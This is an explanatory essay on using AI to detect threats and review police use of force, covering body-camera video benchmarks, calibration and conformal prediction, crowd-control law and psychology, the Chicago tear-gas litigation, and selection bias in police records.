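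Repeated alerts can create false confidence. In the first column of the table, a second alert would raise the chance of an attack from 4.5% to 69% if its errors were independent of the first one's. Two video frames of the same crisp packet are not independent, because whatever caused the false alert in one frame is still there in the next. The neighbour's phone call and the dispatcher's message based on it are likewise one piece of evidence.

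### How well AI reads police video

In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested how well AI handles the first two steps, recognising events and assigning them to people. They ran four systems on 27 publicly released body-worn recordings from 16 UK police forces, totalling 118 minutes. Earlier tools for police footage analysed only the audio, and Mustafa and Husain know of no previous published test of models that analyse the video itself.

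Each system had to list events with start and end times and identify by role who did what to whom. It also had to transcribe the speech and label each line as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else. GPT-5 then sorted the reported events into 16 types, such as Taser use, an assault on officers or a victim mistaken for a suspect. A reported event counted as correct if it matched the type of an event in the reference list and the time they shared was at least 30% of the total time the two covered.

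| System | Event score | Event score in shouting or crowd noise | Reported events without support in the footage | Utterances with the wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's own pipeline | 63.1 | 49.7 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 44.9 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 38.2 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 37.8 | 29.5% | 47.6% |

The event score (F1) combines the share of reported events that are correct with the share of real events the system finds, and a perfect score is 100. All four systems also scored 13 to 17 points lower on recordings longer than five minutes than on those under two.

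"Without support" also includes events that the footage supports only partly and events too unclear to decide. An AI judge applied this category and agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 sample events. The judge wrongly accepted one of the 25 events that the humans had rejected, but with so few cases, its true rate of such errors could be almost one in five. The speaker figures also count lines that the system missed altogether.

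Mustafa and Husain point out that attributing one person's threat to another would be among the worst errors for a suspect. The microphone's position can make this error more likely. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) reports that in recordings from Rochester, New York, speech from the officer wearing the camera was often clear, but civilians' speech was harder to separate out. A system might therefore record an officer's order to show a hand and miss a civilian's explanation of why he can't.

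The UK systems also received only one video frame per second. In *Barnes*, the officer fired two seconds after jumping onto the car, so such a system would have received about two frames in that time.

This was a small pilot. News outlets supplied 24 of the 27 recordings, often edited, and the selection favours severe and high-profile incidents over routine ones. Only three recordings were mostly shouting or crowd noise. Other AI models drafted the reference list of events, which people then corrected, so it may still lack events those models missed. The systems may have seen some of the videos in training, and each ran only once. The small lead of Mustafa and Husain's own pipeline over Gemini is therefore weak evidence that it is better, and newer models may well outperform both. The drop in performance on noisy recordings is stronger evidence because it affected all four systems.

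The test also did not cover the later steps. Its instructions barred the general-purpose models from inferring intent or mental state, so even a perfect score would not show whether a system can estimate the chance of an attack. Mustafa and Husain say the outputs should not inform reviews of force without independent human and legal review.

A high overall score can hide a failure to detect rare events. In *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage*, Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify ten-second clips by how much movement they contained. The most accurate model was right 88% of the time, but none of the models ever detected a foot pursuit. About 81% of the labelled clips were routine, so a program that always answered "routine" would have scored nearly as well. Human annotators could mark a clip "unknown" if it was too dark or blurred,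 and the models most often misread those clips as high activity. A threat detector that made the same mistake would raise its estimate of the threat when the evidence was weakest.

### When 90% means 90%

Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues also found that their models' confidence was often low on clips people had found hard. That is encouraging, but a decision rule requires accurate confidence figures. Calibration is the match between a system's stated probabilities and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated system assigns each of 100 people a 20% chance of attacking, about 20 of them will attack.

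A system has to separate dangerous people from harmless ones as well as be calibrated. If it assigned everyone the average rate of attack, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for judging whether a particular person is dangerous.

A score can mean something different when the system moves to a new place. If a gun detector is calibrated on images half of which show guns, a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the object is a gun. If only 1 image in 1,000 shows a gun at the school where it is installed, the same score means odds of 9 to 999, or slightly under 1%, assuming that guns and harmless objects look the same in both places. Readers can't treat the 90% in the Omnilert complaint as a nine-in-ten chance without knowing what images the company used to calibrate the system.

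A developer can correct such scores by running the system on recent local footage and counting how often each score turns out to be right. This is feasible for guns, since somebody can usually check what the object was, but much harder for attacks, because police action hides the outcome. If officers fire a Taser at the man, nobody learns whether he would have attacked. Using only the cases where officers held back would bias the estimate, probably downwards, because officers tend to hold back when people look less dangerous.

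### Sets of answers with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. To get a 90% guarantee, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Collect 99 cases with known answers that the system did not see in training.
2. For each case, calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the probability the system gave to the correct answer.
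3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff.
4. In a new case, keep every answer whose error score is no higher than the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.8, so the system keeps any answer with a probability of at least 0.2. It estimates a probability of 0.45 that the man's hidden hand holds a phone, 0.25 that it holds a knife, 0.22 that it holds nothing and 0.08 that it holds something else. A system that reported only its best guess would report a phone. The conformal set is phone, knife or nothing, so the officers can see that the evidence has not ruled out a knife.

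The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the sets may then be too large to be useful. It requires the new case to be exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. Random draws from the same stream of cases meet this requirement.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 10 of 1,000 people at doorways hold knives, a 95% guarantee allows 50 errors, and all 10 knife cases could be among them. A developer can prevent this by using only knife cases to set a separate cutoff, but needs at least 19 such cases for a 95% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, the method must include "knife" in every set.

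Changed conditions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose 90% of the calibration cases come from daylight, where the sets miss the right answer 5% of the time, and 10% come from darkness, where they miss it 55% of the time. The overall error rate is the guaranteed 10%, but an officer who works only at night faces a rate of 55%. A new camera, another city or a noisy protest could have a similar effect, and the drop in Mustafa and Husain's event scores suggests that noise alone can matter considerably. Thousands of frames from 27 recordings would not fix this, because frames from one incident resemble each other far more than they resemble frames from another.

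Giving the night cases more weight can restore the guarantee if the developer knows how the mix of conditions has changed and the calibration set contains enough night cases. Other methods enlarge the prediction sets after each mistake, but they work only when police find out the right answer quickly, which often doesn't happen.

### What the decision rule needs

A system that sends only "armed: knife" to the decision rule discards most of what the rule needs. For the doorway, a more useful record might look like this:

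| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Attack within a minute if officers stay back | About 7%, plausible range 2% to 20% |
| Right hand | Not visible; a phone, a knife and nothing are all possible |
| Sources | One neighbour, who said he "might have a knife"; the dispatcher's message repeats her report |
| Missing facts | Whether she saw a knife, whether he can hear, whether anyone else is in the flat |
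| Conditions | Dim stairwell, unlike most of the test footage |
| Status | Updated 40 seconds ago, not withdrawn |

With k = 1, the barrier passes against talking across this whole range, and the Taser never passes against the barrier, so the officers can move back without first finding out what is in his hand. If there were no barrier, the 0.17 threshold for the Taser would fall inside the range, and the choice could depend on a fact the officers don't have. Someone could ring the neighbour to ask what she saw.

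The sources entry stops the rule from counting her report twice. The status entry deals with the failure at Kenwood High School, where police responded even though the alert had been cancelled. Any withdrawal has to reach everyone who received the alert, including officers already on their way.

An officer in a stairwell can't read a table, and Taylor's results suggest that a word like "appears" is too weak a warning. A short message could say what is unconfirmed, such as "caller unsure, nobody has seen a knife", though it would need testing in a simulator before police relied on it. The software and any later reviewer can use the full record, which should show when each entry arrived because American courts judge force by what the officer knew at the time.

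## Force against crowds

A Taser fired at the man in the doorway would have hurt mainly him. Suppose instead that 500 people are protesting in a street and five are throwing bottles at the police. Tear gas fired at those five reaches everyone around them. If it spreads over the whole street, 99% of the people who breathe it have thrown nothing. A flashbang, a grenade that stuns people with noise and light, is no more selective.

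Resistance is harder to recognise in a crowd. When police order everyone to leave, some people may not hear the loudspeaker over the chanting, and others may hear it but be unable to move until the people around them do. On camera, both groups look like protesters who have decided to stay.

Police could arrest the five throwers instead, but they would have to identify them first. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless people would flag about five of the other 495. Even if it also flagged every thrower, about half the people it flagged would be innocent. An officer can check a flagged person again before making an arrest, but police can't do that for each person exposed to gas.

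### The rules on assemblies

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, protects peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly* interprets that article. Because the committee monitors the treaty, its interpretation is influential, but unlike the treaty, it does not bind governments.

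General Comment 37 requires police to judge people individually. Isolated violence by some participants does not make the others, or the assembly as a whole, violent. Police may disperse an assembly only in exceptional cases, when it is no longer peaceful as a whole or when they cannot handle an imminent threat of serious violence by milder means, such as arresting the people responsible.

*General Comment No. 37*, a guide from ICNL, a legal organisation that works on freedom of assembly, summarises the rules on force. Even when police disperse a crowd, they should avoid force if they can and otherwise use the minimum. They may use weapons that affect a whole area, such as tear gas and water cannon, only as a last resort, after giving people a warning and a chance to leave. They must never use firearms to disperse an assembly. Another ICNL summary adds that only officers trained in policing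 assemblies should do this work, not the military.

Whether people have had a chance to leave depends on how far the loudspeaker carries, which exits are open and how fast people can get through them. If the only open exit lets through 100 people a minute, a crowd of 500 needs at least five minutes. A system that recommended gas one minute after the warning would break the rule, even if a police manual gave one minute as the standard wait.

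The UN Human Rights Committee also discussed drones and autonomous weapons while drafting the document. Christof Heyns, who led the drafting, told members that "meaningful" now appeared before "human intervention" in the relevant paragraph. The final text rules out systems that, once police have deployed them, can use lethal or less-lethal force on participants without meaningful human intervention. This would exclude a drone that chose its own targets in a crowd, however accurate, but could allow one that a pilot flies and fires remotely.

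### How force can unite a crowd

Police tactics often reflect a theory of crowds, even if nobody states it. The nineteenth-century writer Gustave Le Bon thought that people in a crowd lose their reason. Stott (2026) argues in *Crowd psychology and the politics of co‐production* that versions of this idea survived in modern psychology and in public-order policing. If Le Bon was right, and five people in a crowd of 500 are throwing things, police would gain little by separating those five from the other 495, because any of the others might be next.

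The psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott and John Drury offer a different account, the elaborated social identity model. Reicher developed it in *The Battle of Westminster* (1996) from a clash between students and police in November 1988. Stott and Drury later applied it to a riot at a demonstration against the poll tax, a British local tax. In simplified form, a protest becomes a riot in these steps:

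1. The crowd is mixed. Most people have come to protest peacefully and see the few who want a fight as different from themselves.
2. Police regard the whole crowd as dangerous and use force on people whatever they have done.
3. Peaceful protesters consider this unjust. They now have something in common with the people who wanted a fight, because the police are treating them all alike.
4. Fighting back starts to seem legitimate, and the people already doing it gain influence.
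5. Unity makes people feel strong enough to resist.
6. Police take the resistance as proof that they were right about the crowd, and use more force.

Under the model, force doesn't always unite a crowd. If officers arrest a bottle-thrower in front of people who also want the bottles to stop, step 3 doesn't necessarily follow. *An integrated approach to crowd psychology and public order policing* (Reicher, Stott and colleagues, 2004) therefore advises police to learn what different groups in a crowd want, and to prioritize helping the lawful groups as much as controlling the others.

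### Two police forces at one tournament

During the 2004 European football championship in Portugal, two police forces handled England fans differently. Stott, Adang and colleagues (2006), in *Variability in the collective behaviour of England fans at Euro2004*, watched the crowds, spoke to about 74 fans and collected 102 online questionnaires. The force responsible for the cities had based its plan on the model, so it put small numbers of officers in ordinary uniform among the fans and kept riot squads nearby but out of sight. The force responsible for small towns used riot squads much more visibly in Albufeira, a beach resort.

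On the night before England's first match, 400 to 500 fans, many of them drunk, blocked the traffic in a Lisbon square. About 15 officers left, came back with helmets on their belts and gradually moved the crowd off the road. They detained two to four people. Other fans threw things, and a group of 15 to 30 advanced on the police line. One fan ran out in front of the group and shouted, "We're English, where's your pride?" He and others urged the group not to fight. The group moved into a side street, and the police withdrew some officers.

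In Albufeira a few nights later, about 20 fans attacked a bar with chairs and tables, and police charged them with batons. Most of the other fans moved away, and several cursed the attackers for starting trouble. An officer then knocked one of these critics to the ground with a baton. When somebody threw a plastic chair, police charged the entire group, and some fans began to fight back. Things had calmed down by 2.55 a.m., when about 20 riot officers started hitting fans standing at a road junction, after which more missiles were thrown.

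Police used force in both places, but in Lisbon they aimed it at the people causing trouble. Lisbon also had troublemakers, so their presence alone can't explain the riots. The British court orders that kept more than 2,500 fans at home can't explain the riots either, because they applied to the whole tournament.

Still, nobody assigned the two styles of policing at random. One setting was a strip of bars at two in the morning and the other was a city square, and the Albufeira police were responding to an attack already under way. The researchers had also helped to shape the city force's plan, which gave them a stake in its success. They did not follow the same fans from place to place, and much of their evidence about motives comes from what people told them. One man in Albufeira said he had thrown a glass and a table at the police only to escape a baton charge, which may be true but may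 also be an excuse.

In *Tackling football hooliganism* (2008), Stott, Adang and colleagues added structured observations and a survey of fans, and attributed the lack of disorder largely to the low-key policing. Their data come from the same tournament, so this is not an independent test.

Experiments can isolate causes, but so far they have been much smaller. *The effect of apparent Police power at demonstrations against right‐wing populism* (Becker, Hartwich and Radke, 2024) reports experiments in which people wearing virtual-reality headsets walked on a treadmill through a demonstration with about 150 simulated protesters. After three and a half minutes, police in regular uniform or riot gear blocked the way. The 155 participants in the first experiment rated the police's legitimacy at 4.9 out of 7 in regular uniform and 4.0 in riot gear. Their wish to resist was slightly lower with riot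 gear, but that difference could easily be chance. In the second experiment, with 97 people, riot gear increased the intention to resist, especially among those who identified only weakly with the protest.

These experiments are decent evidence that police appearance affects legitimacy, and mixed evidence that it affects resistance. The simulated police only stood there, so the experiments do not cover gas or batons. The experiments also measured what people said they wanted to do, which may differ from what they would do on the street.

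Other researchers question how much identity explains. Stott and Radburn report in *Understanding crowd conflict* that some sociologists think people's actions and feelings in the immediate situation are enough to explain whether a protest turns violent. Stott and Radburn reply that inequality, law and past policing also matter, and concede that psychology alone can't explain riots. They also say the August 2011 riots in England spread partly because people saw the police lose control in the first location. Police restraint can therefore also lead to harm later if it looks like weakness.

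### Five throwers become ten

In the earlier example of the street with 500 protesters, suppose each of the five throwers does 1 unit of harm a minute. Gas drives all five away at once. It does only 0.005 units of harm to each person on average, or 2.5 units across the crowd. But it also makes 2% of the other 495 protesters hostile, and from the second minute these roughly 10 people throw bottles in place of the original five.

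| Period scored (invented numbers) | Total harm without gas | Total harm with gas |
|---|---|---|
| First minute | 5 | 2.5 |
| First two minutes | 10 | 12.5 |
| First ten minutes | 50 | 92.5 |

A system that scores only the next minute counts the gas as a success, because the throwing stops. The gas averts 5 units of harm and imposes 2.5, so it passes the comparison rule even at k = 2. A minute later there are 10 throwers, and gas passes the same rule by a wider margin. Each recommendation is correct under the system's scoring, but the crowd grows more hostile.

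Checking the system's forecasts against events might not reveal that police force caused the violence. Suppose the system predicts that 10 people will turn violent. Police fire gas in response, 10 people turn violent, and the prediction looks accurate even if the gas provoked them. To find the error, a developer would need separate forecasts with and without gas, and records of similar crowds on which police did not use it.

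Over ten minutes, the gas does less total harm than doing nothing only if fewer than about 1.1% of the bystanders (about five people) turn hostile. None of the studies above estimates that percentage, and they are far too imprecise to distinguish 1% from 2%.

Police may not need to know it if they have a better option. Suppose the officers can step back out of range, which cuts the harm from bottles to 1 unit a minute. Even in the first minute, gas then prevents only 1 unit more harm than stepping back does, and it causes 2.5 units. Over ten minutes, gas leads to less total harm than stepping back only if none of the 495 bystanders turns hostile. Stepping back works less well when the bottles are aimed at people who can't move, such as those trapped in a doorway.

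### Tear gas in Chicago

In autumn 2025 the US government stepped up immigration arrests in and around Chicago, in what it called Operation Midway Blitz. Protesters, journalists and clergy sued over the force that federal agents used at demonstrations. On 6 November Judge Sara Ellis of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that restricted the agents' use of crowd-control weapons. She gave her reasons two weeks later in a 233-page opinion, *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2025).

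Ellis compared the agents' accounts with video, much of it from their own body cameras. The government had picked out some of these clips for her to support its case.

| Incident | Government account | Ellis's finding |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September, outside the Broadview detention centre | An unruly crowd threw dangerous objects "without provocation" | People were standing with signs. Agents fired flashbangs, gas and pepper balls almost at once, without warning. Someone threw an object back afterwards. |
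| 26 September, Broadview | Protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile" | They were simply standing at least 30 feet away when agents first used force. |
| 23 October, Little Village | A rock hit Gregory Bovino, a Border Patrol chief, before he threw gas | The rock came afterwards. |

Bovino changed his account of the rock during three days of questioning under oath. He first conceded that the rock had hit him only after he threw the gas, but said another rock had nearly hit him beforehand. On the last day he admitted that nobody had thrown a rock at him before the first canister.

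The government argued that agents had acted only against people who were violent or obstructive, or who were "intermingled" with them. It described less-lethal weapons as the most effective way to push back an entire crowd. It also said they caused no permanent harm, which conflicts with the injury studies described earlier. A supervising agent testified that tear gas "doesn't harm people".

Ellis agreed that protecting federal staff and property was a compelling aim. But she held that a few people's unlawful acts do not make a peaceful assembly unlawful, and that police should arrest those responsible. She relied on the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly. Under the strict test she applied, a restriction on protest fails if a less restrictive one would serve the same purpose. This test is close to the necessity test and leads to much the same result as General Comment 37.

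Part of the problem may be the agencies' written rules, which resemble the lookup tables described earlier. Customs and Border Protection lets its agents saturate an area with pepper powder against individuals who show "active resistance", meaning they physically resist an agent's control. One person's resistance can therefore lead to everyone in the area breathing the powder. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's force continuum lists chemical agents as a "soft" technique, alongside holds for escorting someone away, so a system that followed that ranking would treat gassing 500 people as no worse than leading one person by the arm.

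Bovino also testified that maroon hoodies in the Little Village crowd could indicate gang members or attackers. He could not name a gang that used the colour, though another agent said members of the Latin Kings sometimes wore it. One of the people in maroon on the footage was a city alderman in a sweater and suit jacket. Software trained on agents' reports could learn the same association and apply it to footage from every camera at once.

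In Brighton Park on 4 October, some protesters threw water bottles, but only after agents had used gas and pepper balls and pushed a man to the ground. Ellis found that in many instances the agents appeared to inflame the situation. The social identity model predicts this sequence, although nobody asked the throwers why they did it. A reviewing system has to get the order right, because if it only detected gas and bottles in the same clip, it could conclude that the bottles justified the gas. The AI systems tested on British police video did worse when there was shouting and crowd noise.

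The Seventh Circuit suspended the injunction on 19 November, the day before Ellis published her opinion. Bloomberg Government's *ICE Use-of-Force Injunction in Chicago Paused Pending Appeal* (2025) notes that the judges warned readers not to "overread" the suspension. In early December the plaintiffs asked to drop the case because the agents had left Chicago. In March the court cancelled the injunction and dismissed the appeal in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (2026), without deciding whether the force had been lawful.

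The appeal judges called the injunction overbroad and "constitutionally suspect", chiefly because it had one judge supervise federal agents across the city. They also thought the facts were open to debate. Ellis had found none of the government's witnesses credible, and because the case had ended, no higher court could review that ruling. They wrote that future courts should not adopt her findings without further analysis. Judge Frank Easterbrook shared some of these concerns but dissented, arguing that the court should simply have dismissed an appeal that nobody wanted to pursue.

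Ellis's findings are therefore preliminary. The ones based on video or Bovino's admissions are stronger than those that depend on whose testimony she believed. She accepted that cameras don't capture everything agents face, and the Seventh Circuit described some of the demonstrations as clashes. The opinion is good evidence that particular reports were wrong, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often such reports are wrong.

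### What a simulated crowd can teach

Developers can't test tear gas on real crowds, so a system that recommends tactics might have to train partly in simulation. In an agent-based simulation, each person has a position and a few rules of behaviour. At every step, the program calculates what each person can hear, where they can move and whether they turn hostile. A learning system can try thousands of tactics on the simulated crowd and keep those that do the least harm.

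The physical part of a crowd-control simulation can be quite reliable, because developers can measure how far a loudspeaker carries, how many people fit through an exit and how gas spreads in wind. Even without a theory of why people riot, developers could use this part to test whether a system waits long enough after a warning, or fires gas into a street that people can't leave.

The programmer, however, has to supply the human reaction. With the numbers from the example, gas leads to 92.5 units of harm over ten minutes if 2% of bystanders turn hostile, but only about 25 if 0.5% do, compared with 50 for doing nothing. A system choosing between gas and doing nothing would learn to hold back in the first simulation and fire in the second, because of a single figure that nobody has measured. If the programmer leaves out anger, that figure is zero and gas looks even better. A rule that hostility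 spreads from neighbour to neighbour, in line with Le Bon's view of crowds, could reward breaking up the crowd early.

Language models could play the protesters instead, but then the assumption would be hidden in their training data, which includes Le Bon as well as his critics. Developers could check whether a simulation reproduces the calm in Lisbon and the riot in Albufeira, but many rules would pass this test because two outcomes are too few to distinguish between the rules.

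Virtual reality is an improvement because it lets researchers observe real people's reactions. But Becker and colleagues measured resistance on a seven-point scale, and there is no obvious way to convert a point on that scale into a percentage of people who throw bottles. The other protesters were also computer-generated, so the participants could not win one another over, which is the central process in the social identity model.

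A developer can still run the simulation with many different reaction rates to see which choices depend on the rate. In the example, stepping back does less harm than gas over ten minutes whenever at least one bystander turns hostile, so that ranking hardly depends on the rate. The choice between gas and doing nothing changes at a reaction rate of about 1.1%, so for that choice the system should tell the commander that its answer depends on a guess about the crowd.

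## Learning from police use-of-force records

Police departments hold thousands of files on past uses of force, and a developer could train a system on them instead of writing a rule and choosing k. The developer would show the system many files, each with a label such as "justified" or "excessive", until it could predict the label of a new file. What the system learns depends heavily on who wrote each part of the file.

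Suppose an officer fired a Taser at the man in the doorway. The file might contain the following:

| Part of the file | Who or what supplies it | What a system can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Form listing resistance, force and injuries | The officer or a supervisor | Which force officers use against which resistance |
| Narrative | The officer | How officers explain their force |
| Body-worn video | The officer's camera | What happened in front of the officer, if the camera was on |
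| Review finding | A supervisor or investigator | What the department accepted |

A system trained on use-of-force records may learn to predict the force that officers reported or their department's finding on that force. It then copies the judgment of the officers or the department, and it learns what was proportionate only to the extent that they were right.

Even the title of a report form can imply that the person resisted. Nashville police have replaced "use of force" with "response to resistance", which they consider more accurate, according to *Tenn. Police Department Changes How Officers Describe Use of Force* (Vince, 2026). Under the new term, an officer who grabbed a man standing quietly would still be reporting a response to resistance.

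### Encounters that never became records

Police see far more people than they stop, and they usually keep no record of those they leave alone. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows that these missing records can hide racial discrimination in the use of force, or even make police appear to discriminate in the opposite direction.

For example, suppose officers see 1,000 minority people and 1,000 white people. In each group, 100 are committing an assault and 900 are jaywalking. Officers stop everyone committing an assault, 300 minority jaywalkers and no white jaywalkers. They then use force in 20% of the assault stops and 5% of the jaywalking stops, whatever the person's race.

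| Invented numbers | Minority people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Seen by police | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped | 400 | 100 |
| Subjected to force | 35 | 20 |
| Force per recorded stop | 8.75% | 20% |
| Force per person seen | 3.5% | 2% |

Minority people faced force 75% more often than white people, and all 15 of the extra cases came from stops that officers did not make when the jaywalker was white. Because the police files cover only the stops, officers appear to be harsher on white people. A reviewing system might find each of those 15 uses of force justified by what the person did during the stop, since its data would not show that officers would have let a white jaywalker go without stopping them.

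Knox and colleagues reanalysed New York police stops from 2003 to 2013. After correcting for bias in who was stopped, they estimated that 39% of the force used against Black and Hispanic people was due to discrimination, compared with 10% without the correction. The correction relies on an outside estimate of how many minority stops were discriminatory. It also assumes that officers report all force, although the researchers concede that minor force is more likely to go unreported. I therefore trust the direction of the correction more than the exact figure.

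In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) replied that such records can still answer a narrower question, whether race affects the next decision once police have stopped or arrested someone. This requires "subset ignorability", meaning roughly that people of different races in the records are comparable after the analyst accounts for everything else on file. In the example, if the files list the offence, the analyst can compare assault stops across the two groups. The rate of force is 20% for both, so the analyst correctly concludes that officers did not discriminate at that stage. If the files omit the offence, the analyst has only the misleading rates of 8.75% and 20%.

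Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) object in their rejoinder, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, that the condition holds only if separate biases happen to cancel out, because officers act on suspicions and moods they don't record. This objection is more serious for some decisions than for others. Gaebler and colleagues tested their method on prosecutors' charging decisions in about 20,000 felony arrests, and prosecutors work largely from written reports. An officer deciding whether to use force relies on much that nobody writes down. A system can therefore probably learn how supervisors judge files more reliably than it can learn how officers decide to use force.

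*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) proposes a correction that needs fewer assumptions. The method multiplies the ratio of the two groups' force rates in the records by a bias factor, which is the odds that a stopped person belongs to a minority divided by the same odds for a person police see. In the example, the recorded ratio is 8.75 to 20, or about 0.44. The odds are 4 to 1 among people stopped and 1 to 1 among people seen, so the bias factor is 4 and the corrected ratio is 1.75, which is the true ratio.

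Zhao and colleagues found that the uncorrected New York records might understate the effect of race tenfold or more. But nobody counts the people New York officers see, so the researchers had to use surveys of residents and of people's contacts with police. The size of the correction depends on how good those substitutes are.

Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025), in *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, work around the missing count by comparing officers in Chicago and Seattle who worked the same assignments. They assume that the officers who make the most arrests would arrest anyone a colleague would, and they use those officers' arrests to estimate who is at risk of arrest. Black people made up 56% of those arrested but about 49% of those at risk, so a non-Black person at risk was about three-quarters as likely to be arrested as a Black person at risk.

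Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black people and about 2.85% of arrests of Black people, a gap of 0.55 percentage points. Reducing the 2.3% by a quarter, to account for arrests that officers chose not to make, doubles the gap to 1.1 points. About 70% of the corrected gap remains after controlling for age, gender and type of offence. The assumption about busy officers could fail if those officers specialise in certain offences, though the researchers' statistical test did not reject it.

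These figures imply a bias factor of only about 1.3 in Zhao and colleagues' terms. That is much smaller than New York's, partly because Goncalves and colleagues count only people whom some officer would arrest, which leaves out most of the people police see. A developer who wants to correct a system for selection therefore has to decide which of the people missing from the data to account for.

Files that cover only force incidents also can't show how often police encounters lead to force. A 2019 study by Johnson and colleagues examined people killed in police shootings and reported no bias against minorities. Knox and Mummolo objected that such data show what share of the dead belonged to a minority, but not how often an encounter with a minority person ends in death. If police met 9,000 white people and killed 6, and met 1,000 minority people and killed 4, most of the dead would be white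 even though the death rate would be six times as high for minority people.

A system trained only on force incidents would have no examples of an officer stepping back and nobody getting hurt. It might learn to choose between a Taser and a baton, but not whether to use either. Developers could add some of the many encounters that ended without force. In the Chicago and Seattle data, more than 97% of arrests involved no recorded force. However, an arrest record may not include how the officer persuaded someone to accept handcuffs. The calm encounters may also have been less dangerous from the start, in which case the system could wrongly credit the officers' actions for the outcome.

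Knox and colleagues recommend also counting encounters that never became stops, and outline a study of traffic policing that would do so. Those counts would correct the estimates of discrimination, but counts alone would not teach a system how officers avoided using force.

### What public collections leave out

The FBI has collected national data on police use of force since 2019. Agencies answer 41 questions about each incident. According to the FBI's *Part B. Statistical Methods*, a supervisor or staff member in the unit that investigates force usually translates the agency's own files into standard answers. Participation is voluntary. In 2025, 12,035 of 19,277 agencies took part, and they employed 78% of officers, according to USAFacts' *What FBI data says about law enforcement use-of-force*. The FBI has not yet published total numbers of incidents because it requires participating agencies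 to employ at least 80% of officers first.

Missing incidents are a bigger problem for training than missing agencies. The FBI collects data on an incident only if someone died or was seriously injured, or an officer fired a gun at or towards a person. About 30% of the incidents reported in 2025 ended in death and another 60% in serious injury. The data exclude Taser shocks that left only dart wounds, so a system that estimated harm from them would predict that force nearly always causes serious injury or death.

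In each of the five years available, the most common resistance in the collection was failing to obey an order or otherwise resisting passively. The man in the doorway, who does not show his hand when told to, would therefore resemble a typical entry in a dataset where almost every case ended badly, and a carelessly built system could treat silence as a sign of grave danger.

California's state data collection has much the same limits. The California Department of Justice (2026) notes that the law's "narrow definition" restricts its report to incidents with a death, a serious injury or gunfire, whether an officer or a civilian used the force. News From The States reports that the Trump administration shut down a separate misconduct database for federal officers in 2025.

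California has also made many of the files themselves public. A 2018 state law, the Right to Know Act, lets the public request records of police shootings, serious injuries and certain kinds of misconduct, such as lying. A coalition of journalists, lawyers and researchers sends requests to nearly 700 agencies every year. Its Police Records Access Project, built by UC Berkeley and Stanford University, opened to the public in August 2025 with about 1.5 million pages from nearly 500 agencies (Price (2025), in *Research Tools*). Gov1's *Calif. police misconduct database opens to the public* reports about 12,000 cases.

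The files arrived disorganised, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit, helped to sort them. HRDAG's *Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025) describes how language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) extracted names, dates, places and types of force. The models then grouped documents about the same event, such as a police report, an internal investigation and a coroner's report. By September 2025 they had identified more than 15,000 incidents. People annotated a sample of the documents by hand so that the team could measure the models' mistakes.

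The team also compares the files with state databases to find incidents that agencies failed to disclose. Overlapping lists can also be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose the project has 600 incidents, a state database has 500, and 400 appear in both. The project has found 80% of the state's incidents. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were 600 ÷ 0.8 = 750 altogether. The two lists contain 700 different incidents, so about 50 are on neither. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent, and it would be too low if an agency hid the same incidents from both.

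The project's main advantage for a developer is that it holds whole investigations from hundreds of agencies. But its sorted data suit a search engine better than a training set, because HRDAG put precision (how often an extracted fact is correct) ahead of recall (how many of the true cases the models find). If the models found 700 of 1,000 Taser incidents and were nearly always right about those, a journalist would still have many cases to read, but a system trained on the data would underestimate how often police use Tasers by 30%.

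Simple keyword searches overcount the use of weapons because officers list their standard equipment in nearly every report, so the words "pepper spray" appear whether or not anybody sprayed it. The public site also withholds records that contain sensitive material, including medical details, according to HRDAG's *How LLMs Made the Police Records Access Project Possible*. This protects the people involved, but an AI system needs the medical details to learn how much harm each weapon does.

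### The option nobody tried

A use-of-force record contains only the result of the option the officer chose. If an officer stopped a man with a Taser and left him with two small puncture wounds, nobody knows whether another minute of talking would have spared him the wounds or got an officer stabbed. More video wouldn't answer that question, because a camera films only what happened. To judge whether the Taser was necessary, a system has to estimate the result of talking from other cases.

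Off-policy evaluation uses cases that people decided in their usual way to estimate how a new decision rule would perform. For example, a developer could use a department's files on 200 similar doorway calls to estimate how many people would get hurt if officers always stepped back.

| Invented numbers | Man calm | Man agitated |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 100 | 100 |
| Officers stepped back | 80 | 20 |
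| Someone got hurt after they stepped back | 4 | 6 |

Of the 100 calls where officers stepped back, 10 ended with someone hurt, which suggests a risk of 10%. But most of those men were calm. Off-policy evaluation corrects for this by weighting each call by 1 divided by the probability that officers would choose that option in that situation. Each calm call counts 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8) and each agitated call counts 5 times (1 ÷ 0.2). Someone was hurt in 4 of the calm calls and 6 of the agitated ones, so the weighted number is 4 × 1.25 + 6 × 5 = 35 out of 200, or 17.5%.

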